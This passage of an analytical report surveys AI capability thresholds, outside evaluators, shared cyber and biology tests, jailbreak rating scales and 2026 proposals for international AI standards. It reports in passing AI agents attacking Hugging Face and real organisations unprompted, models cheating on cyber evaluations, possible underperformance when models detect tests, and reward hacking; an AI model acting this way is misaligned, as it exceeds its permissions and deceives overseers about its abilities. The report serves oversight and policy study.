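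The larger change was to what happens when a threshold is met. Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards at a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the company had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. Anthropic replaced that promise in its February 2026 rewrite, less than nine months before it declared the new threshold met. The current policy instead contains plans for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

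Anthropic's commitment to delay while it is ahead probably does not apply either. It applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had started to speed up its own development across the industry.

### Embedded evaluators

Competition may also have led to a stricter promise that autumn. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

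Amodei argued for slowing the pace of AI progress, with evaluators as the first step, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Anthropic would accept evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he thought common limits on the pace of progress needed coordination between companies and, eventually, governments.

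OpenAI followed quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI then made the same commitment. This is one of the clearest cases of a stricter practice spreading from one leading developer to another before any law required it, as Amodei's "race to the top" idea predicts.

The Hugging Face incident is a competing explanation. OpenAI had its own strong reason to accept outside scrutiny after its agents' attacks, which METR had already investigated. Both companies may have responded to the same event, with Anthropic announcing its response first. Altman's quick support is consistent with both explanations.

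The companies then gave evaluators less access than promised. Mowshowitz credits both with letting evaluators in, but finds that they have not provided full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A rival can copy a public promise in a day, but opening its internal systems to outsiders takes longer and costs more.

METR's investigation of Anthropic's acceleration was separate from the embedded programme, but it shows what such access can involve. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, and forecasts for a future model. It also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld some information and could redact anything non-public from METR's published report.

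METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, and it means that competition limits how far outsiders can verify a threshold, even when a company invites them in.

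A developer gives up much less by accepting evaluators than by slowing down. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic nevertheless delayed training its next model in November, so its written position was again a poor guide to its actions.

### Why timing cannot prove that competition caused a change

The February 2026 rewrite is the strongest case for competition weakening a threshold, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason. But other things changed around the same time. Anthropic was finding it harder to tell whether its models had crossed their thresholds. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had come to think that specific commitments were the wrong strategy, and he had not worked at the company when it made them. Anthropic had also closed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, 12 days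 before the new policy took effect.

Tech Trenches presents the policy changes alongside Anthropic's valuation, which rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026, but declines to conclude that one caused the other. That caution is right because the valuation, the abilities of Anthropic's models and the pressure from rivals all grew over the same period, so almost any change to the policy would have come soon after an increase in each.

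Anthropic's own explanation helps, but it isn't conclusive, because a developer that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons could still blame its rivals. Nor can the date of the change be matched to a particular competitor's release, since Anthropic said it was acting on how it expected rivals to behave and that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The order of publication is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI published its exception ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, but Anthropic's older policies already contained a warning about rivals. The companies could have borrowed from each other, or each could have seen independently that a strict promise puts it at a disadvantage when competitors have not made the same one.

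Internal records of the decisions would be better evidence, as would an example of a company loosening one safeguard after a rival's release while leaving unrelated safeguards alone. OpenAI's exception could eventually provide a public case. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that another developer's release has changed the risk, and it has promised to acknowledge any adjustment it makes.

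## Shared tests and a calculated common threshold

Developers that disagree about thresholds can still use the same tests. Reporting a score commits a company to very little, and a government institute can test a downloadable model without the developer's help. Some tests have therefore spread to companies and countries that share no threshold, but they still don't agree on which result should trigger safeguards. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate a common threshold using the companies' own wording and estimates of harm.

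### A British test for American and Chinese models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack used to test both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack from start to finish. The model starts with access to the network and must complete the remaining steps by itself.

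According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI included its result in the report it published with GPT-5.5. UK AISI itself published the result for Mythos Preview. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed one attempt in ten and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

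This is close to a common test, because the numbers for all these models come from the same simulated network. But UK AISI and CAISI set no pass mark. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, but did not say how Moonshot should respond. The simulated network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on it is weaker evidence that a model could attack well-protected targets.

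The Virology Capabilities Test, an automated test that the nonprofit SecureBio helped create, has also spread between companies. Because the leading models already outscore human experts on it, Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level performance as a precondition for concern, not the trigger. They consider Anthropic's uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with a model's help, the most relevant evidence about biological risk. But only Anthropic runs these trials, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

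### Access before release

An institute needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before its release. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly, and the US institute signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. Later that year, the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. UK AISI has since announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

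These arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and the 2026 US executive order keeps pre-release access voluntary. They also spread the tests without settling what should follow from a result. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic had no cyber threshold that the result could cross.

Safety risks may limit how many institutes can run such tests. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. In October it described the security changes it had made and the work it still had to do. An institute with less money or experience would find it harder to contain the same models.

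### What the international network has agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

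The network has run joint tests to improve its methods. The second tested models in different languages (Japan AISI, *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*). The third, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems, according to NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

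In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI says it covers how to choose a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep records, which are all important parts of an evaluation definition. UK AISI does not mention a pass mark in its summary.

Much of this guidance seems to have come from the United States. In February, CAISI (2026) wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmark tests, and that it would keep advocating for US interests. CAISI has a reason to overstate its influence, but UK AISI, which coordinates the network this year, also says the guidance builds most notably on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. This is better evidence that one state's method is becoming international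 than most company frameworks provide for thresholds.

Secrecy may stop the most important tests from spreading as far as the guidance. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as weapons-related questions and details of jailbreaks. Published questions could help attackers, and they could spoil the test by ending up in training data. A shared test of weapons knowledge might therefore stay within a group of institutes that trust one another, which would make it hard to extend to both the United States and China.

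### Why one pass mark can mean different things

A test result depends on how much computing the model can use during the test. Evaluators usually limit this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The institute's standard limit is 100 million. A developer that stopped every attempt at 20 million could truthfully report that its model never completed the attack, even if the model usually would with 100 million.

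The token budget also affects time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. For the newest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If two countries set a threshold at eight hours, but one tested with the smaller budget and the other with the larger, the same model would be below the threshold in the first country and above it in the second.

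UK AISI sometimes uses the lower limit of 2.5 million tokens because it keeps results comparable over time, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often on UK AISI's shorter tasks that it cannot calculate a horizon. The limit works for tracking a trend, but a threshold needs to reflect what an attacker with more money could do. Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a fixed low limit understates ability more with each generation. UK AISI and the evaluator Irregular both found that success rates kept rising with larger budgets.

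A model's results can change even when its name and the test stay the same. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview initially completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times, and reported three successes for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues compare six successes with two, which combines the later figure for Mythos Preview with the earlier one for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally capable, their results would differ by at least as much as six against three about 37% of the time, compared with 17% for six against two. The evidence that Mythos Preview was more capable is therefore even weaker.

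Companies can also run different versions of a test under one name. CyberGym, for example, tests models on finding and exploiting software flaws. The best published success rate that Anterola and colleagues cite for its full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but on a subset of the tasks and with its own test software. The models also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the setup alone. Still, a pass mark of, say, 50% on CyberGym is meaningless unless everyone uses the same version.

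A high score can mislead as well. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Two laboratories could see the same behaviour but report different scores if only one checked the records and excluded the attempts in which the model cheated.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum is drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks that get around a model's cyber safeguards. It gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*:

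- how much it adds to what attackers could already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can use it
- how easily someone can find it

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, much like the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

The draft has almost the same four scores as one that Anthropic published in July. In both, the first score limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools cannot rate highly. These choices are specific enough to suggest that one draft influenced the other or that the same people worked on both. Anthropic is a founding member of the forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the new draft. Anthropic had said it wanted a common standard to help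 developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms.

Both drafts measure a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. It would have been severe then, but it would score zero today because every scanner can find the flaw. This method is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it has the same weakness as Meta's baseline, since scores fall as dangerous help becomes more widely available.

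The forum's involvement follows a route that Pistillo (2025) recommended for capability measures in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. Pistillo wanted developers to reach a preliminary consensus through the forum on standardising the simpler abilities that a model must have before it can do something highly dangerous. National or international standards bodies would then complete the work. The jailbreak scale takes the first of these steps, but it measures how badly a safeguard has failed, so a regulator cannot use it to determine whether the model behind the safeguard has crossed a capability threshold.

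### The calculation of expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want a common floor with a shared measurement. For misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack, add up the differences, and multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model:

added harm = release factor × sum of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

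Their figures for ransom attacks on large companies illustrate the method. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and $4 million of harm per success:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview leads to 10% more attempts. They give these a 60% chance of success, taken directly from its six completions in ten on The Last Ones:

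5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The estimate of added harm counts only the additional attempts, so it could be too low. If existing attackers also used the model and raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, this type of attack would cause another $20 billion of harm.

The added harm across ten types of attack is about $67.9 billion a year when the public can use the model without extra safety filters. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's and New York's laws. The table gives the added harm, in billions of dollars a year, for each form of release under three estimates of the harm cybercrime causes without AI.

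| Form of release | $100 billion without AI | $500 billion without AI | $1,000 billion without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

On the central estimate, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public release to get below $1 billion. Safety filters don't reduce access nearly that much, but restricting the model to vetted customers does. A company that accepted the calculation would therefore have to keep its most capable model from the general public. Most companies have given up much less than this to reduce cyber risk. Anterola and colleagues stress, however, that their calculation should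 inform thresholds and not decide releases.

The calculation also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. To test how much this matters, they reduced the harm from simple, high-volume attacks such as phishing, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. These attacks account for $49.65 billion of the total harm. Cutting that amount by 75% lowers the total to about $30.7 billion, and removing it entirely lowers the total to $18.25 billion.

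### How far the dollar figures can be trusted

Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves. They divided the $500 billion of existing harm among the ten types of attack so that the parts would add up to the total. They cite no source for the release factors, and a real audit would need data on how often identity checks, filters and other safeguards fail. They acknowledge this and call the numbers illustrative.

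The $500 billion estimate comes from another study, whose 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every figure in the calculation changes in proportion to this estimate. The estimate also includes spending on defence, which is not the kind of damage California's law counts.

The 60% chance of success is probably too high, because it comes from a network without active defenders. When the researchers estimated the chance stage by stage, using another study's figures for a similar kind of attack, they got 8.4%. They did not reconcile the two estimates and used 60% in the total.

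Their conclusion that public access exceeds the $1 billion reference holds when each of these changes is made separately. With the 8.4% figure, the total is still about $52 billion. But if defenders also stopped all the additional high-volume attacks and the existing harm were $100 billion, the total would fall to about $0.55 billion, below the reference. That combination is optimistic, especially about defence, but it shows that the conclusion is less secure than testing one assumption at a time suggests.

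A bigger problem for a threshold is that the calculation gives similar results for models with different abilities. The estimate is $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and about $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed it in two. It is still about $49.9 billion for a model with no completions, because the estimate for high-volume attacks stays the same. All three totals are around 50 or more times the reference, so a $1 billion limit would not explain why safeguards should start at the first completed attack.

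The comparison with the law is even weaker, because California's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The largest part comes from nearly two million account thefts at $10,000 each. Only two of the ten types of attack cause at least $1 billion of harm per success on average. For those two, the paper's inputs imply about $10 million of added expected harm a year and roughly a 1 in 380 chance of an additional successful attack in any year.

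Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. Millions of small thefts matter, but a threshold based on them addresses a different risk from the catastrophes that California's law and most safety frameworks describe.

### The proposed cyber floor

The floor, which does not depend on the dollar figures, is a single completion of The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. A model that reached it would need stronger safeguards. The test software and number of attempts would be fixed in advance. Anterola and colleagues chose this point because no model before 2026 had completed the test. They argue that the difference between no completions and some is harder to dispute than a particular percentage. Harder tests, such as finding new software flaws or breaking into well-defended networks, would mark higher levels.

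They used a confidence interval, a range of success rates consistent with the test results, to try to stop a single lucky attempt from deciding the outcome. The floor applies when the lower end of the range is above zero, but with their method this happens after any success. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so the rule is equivalent to checking whether the model succeeded at least once.

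The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a model completes the attack 5% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once is:

10 attempts: 1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

50 attempts: 1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

A company that ran ten attempts would probably report that this model was below the floor, while one that ran fifty would almost certainly report that it was above. The paper requires companies to fix the number of attempts beforehand but does not propose one, so adopting the floor as written would leave an important part of the test undecided.

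A floor set at a fixed number would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike, whereas the companies' own policies treated them differently. It would now also cover Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI report that four publicly released closed models had already completed the test, the best in seven of ten attempts. The first threshold still identifies models that may need protection, but it no longer distinguishes the leading American models from one another. Somebody would have to keep updating the tests, and UK AISI currently controls the one the floor depends on.

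Anterola and colleagues describe the floor as verifiable but not yet enforceable. Outsiders can run the cyber test, but no authority can currently penalise a company for failing to meet an industry-wide floor. The proposal also does not specify which safeguards a company must add, so two companies could agree that their models had crossed the floor and respond very differently.

### Why there is no biological floor

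The companies' wording is most similar for biological weapons in the hands of non-experts, but Anterola and colleagues could not turn that wording into a number. For cybercrime, they could start from surveys and records of losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data to check an estimate against. The researchers would need experts to judge how likely a hypothetical attacker is to succeed at each stage, with and without AI.

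The effect of a model's help depends on which stage it improves. In an invented example, a novice has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of completing the practical work, so the overall chance of success is 0.5%. Perfect help with planning could only double this to 1%, while help that raised the practical chance to 10% would raise it to 5%. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models are already strong, and provide much less evidence about the practical stages.

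Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that models had not already mastered, that several companies had validated and that covered the whole process. No test met all three conditions. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. A model might also have underperformed because it detected that the trial was a test.

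The paper therefore only specifies how a future common minimum threshold would be calculated. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Safeguards would apply if, for example, AI doubled the overall chance of success in at least one in ten simulated results, with the gain concentrated in the practical stages. FAR.AI and SaferAI are working on the missing estimates as part of a consortium connected to the EU's AI Act.

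Even then, the floor might apply later than one based on existing law, because it concerns attacks with mass casualties, while California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### A threshold for the speed of AI progress

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues do not estimate harm at all, because nothing comparable has happened before. They measure how fast a company's models improve on an index that combines many benchmarks:

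speed-up = (points gained ÷ time between models) ÷ normal rate of progress

A model crosses the threshold if the speed-up is at least five times the normal rate of progress over three months or more. The normal rate is taken from a fixed period in the past. If it were updated with recent progress, a steady acceleration would keep raising that rate and might never reach the threshold.

For Mythos Preview, this calculation gives a speed-up of 2.7, well below the threshold of five. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year, compared with a normal rate of about 16.4.

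A company could lower its measured speed-up by delaying a release, since the formula normally uses release dates. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 100 days later, the same 16 points would have given a speed-up of only 1.5. The researchers suggest that auditors may need to see when a model became available inside the company. The formula also doesn't distinguish acceleration caused by AI from acceleration caused by buying more computing power. The researchers argue that faster progress deserves attention in either case, because other dangers would arrive sooner.

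The paper describes this threshold as achievable now, mainly because it uses the least demanding of the companies' formulations, OpenAI's. Setting the floor at a fivefold speed-up lets Anthropic keep its stricter rule but gives OpenAI no reason to tighten its own. The top of METR's estimate for Anthropic was a 2.8-fold speed-up, far below the proposed floor, yet days later Anthropic declared that its own threshold had been met.

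## Proposals and agreements for an international standard, 2024 to 2026

A shared test has little effect unless someone sets a threshold and can act when a model exceeds it. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed an institution that could do both, with the United States in the leading role. That September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains no capability threshold.

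### From Seoul to Evian

Ministers had promised in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced none. Its closing statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

In June 2026 the G7 heads of government met AI executives at Evian in France. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), the executives asked for a common way of setting standards, largely because they did not want to follow different rules in each country. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Altman told the governments not to cede their responsibilities to companies like OpenAI.

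Brookings recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and compliance is mandatory. One of its precedents is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. Countries that ignore those rules risk being blacklisted, which damages them in financial markets. The other precedent is the Basel Committee, whose creation Brookings wrongly dates to the 2008 financial crisis.

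However, the standards Brookings describes would mainly govern how AI companies treat other businesses, such as whether application developers can get computing power on fair terms. Enforcing them could still leave governments without a rule for when a model is too dangerous to release.

On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

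### Three executives' plans

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis published their plans within five weeks in June and July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. During the same weeks, the US government restricted two companies' models without a published threshold. A Commerce Department order on foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies therefore had a commercial reason to want predictable rules, even strict ones.

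| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | International Atomic Energy Agency | FINRA, which polices US brokers |
| Models covered | Those above a compute threshold | Left to the forum | Those that reach regularly updated benchmarks |
| Who tests | Qualified third parties | Independent experts in the forum | The standards body |
| Consequence | A government agency can block or withdraw a model | Access depends on following the rules | None at first, later exclusion from the US market |

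Of these proposals, Amodei's includes the strongest enforcement power. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes mandatory tests for cyber abilities, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, after which an agency could stop any model that posed unacceptable risk. The agency would have to decide what level of risk was unacceptable.

The compute threshold in Amodei's plan would only determine which models need testing. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) mentions the threshold but does not give a number. If Congress copied California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the testing requirement would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, judging by the training details Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

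Hassabis proposed that testing begin as voluntary. Developers would share a model with a standards body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers from any country would have to pass them to deploy a frontier model in the United States, whether or not they published its weights. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, the industry would fund the body, independent members would hold a majority on its board, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

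This plan relies on the size of the American market, much as the Brussels effect relies on the size of Europe's. It should work for a company that sells access to a hosted model, but it would be much less effective against a developer that publishes its model's weights abroad, since Americans could still download them. The updated benchmarks could also share the weakness of DeepSeek's relative tiers if the body raised them only to keep pace with the best models.

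In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The threat of losing access would matter most to countries with no good alternative, and less to those that could use a Chinese model a few months behind the American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) says that inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre.

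### Standards with no power to stop a release

OpenAI asked for two kinds of rule in September 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based regulation, and wanted governments to agree on "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's proposal for international technical standards was more modest, covering ways to measure capabilities and progress towards AI that improves itself, human oversight of automated research, and common severity levels for incidents. NDTV Profit reports that these standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements.

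The two requests are compatible, because international bodies could agree on how to measure an AI capability while each country decides by law what a developer must do about the result. But a government could adopt the shared measurements without ever requiring developers to act on the results.

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found under the Linux Foundation, is working on the measurements. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn existing international standards and frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can apply, so that an assessment done for one company or country can be used elsewhere. OpenAI also wants evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools and resources it had, and how they tried to draw out its abilities. This would show when one laboratory passes a model and another fails it because they used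 different token budgets, but it would not settle which budget a threshold should use.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, Leo Schwartz and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a launch by early 2027. According to Stan's summary of the reporting, the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would be modelled on FINRA, but without FINRA's government oversight.

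The companies had first wanted federal oversight but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The reports do not describe any enforcement powers, so it is unclear what would happen to a member that released a model that had failed a test. The authority could gain real influence without legal powers if insurers required certification for coverage or governments required it for contracts.

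### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of its short text. Each company undertakes to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems
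- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord names risks and specifies who should check the controls, but it sets no capability level at which a company must do more or must delay a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method.

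The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose one company designs a filter to block 95% of dangerous requests and it blocks 90%, while another designs a filter to block 50% and it blocks 50%. An auditor who applied the text literally would fault only the first company, although its filter blocks a much larger share of dangerous requests.

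The Accord is weaker in some respects than the Seoul commitments of 2024, because it covers only American companies and does not require them to publish thresholds. It is more specific about auditors and boards, which may help if the companies later agree on what auditors should check. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although its text states that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,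 written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### OpenAI's successive limits

On 30 November, two months after the Accord, OpenAI proposed something much closer to a common capability threshold. The proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improve. To go past each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The main criterion at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

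OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

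If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. Perplexity falls as prediction improves, so a model crosses a threshold on this scale when its perplexity drops below it.

OpenAI's chief scientist had made the technical case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text, so developers should compare their progress on that task. He published OpenAI's own measurements even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

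A company could not get around a perplexity threshold by pretraining more efficiently, which gives it a clear advantage over a compute threshold. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made a similar point, but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

OpenAI based its case for shared limits partly on its own experience. It said that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers were keeping to comparable standards. Its proposal gives no number for the first threshold and no passing score for monitorability, and it does not say who would decide whether a developer had met the criterion.

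### Anthropic's reply on measurement

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures too. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that pretraining loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Developers can make a model much more capable at that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

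OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's paper. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

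Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure once it had consequences. For example, a company could train its model without the kind of text that the official measurement uses. The model would then predict that text badly and appear less capable than it was.

Limiting only pretraining might also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this dangerous because badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Among Anthropic's recent models, those with larger pretrained bases scored better on an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan does not treat this evidence as conclusive, because the larger models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested.

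His alternative combines benchmarks taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded outside auditors, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

The two companies are closer than this exchange suggests, since OpenAI had proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Using several measures makes it harder to keep a dangerous model from triggering the limit, but the developers would need a rule for cases where the measures disagree. GPT-4.5 and o3 might both have been over the limit if any one measure could trigger it, but both might have been under it if all the measures had to agree.

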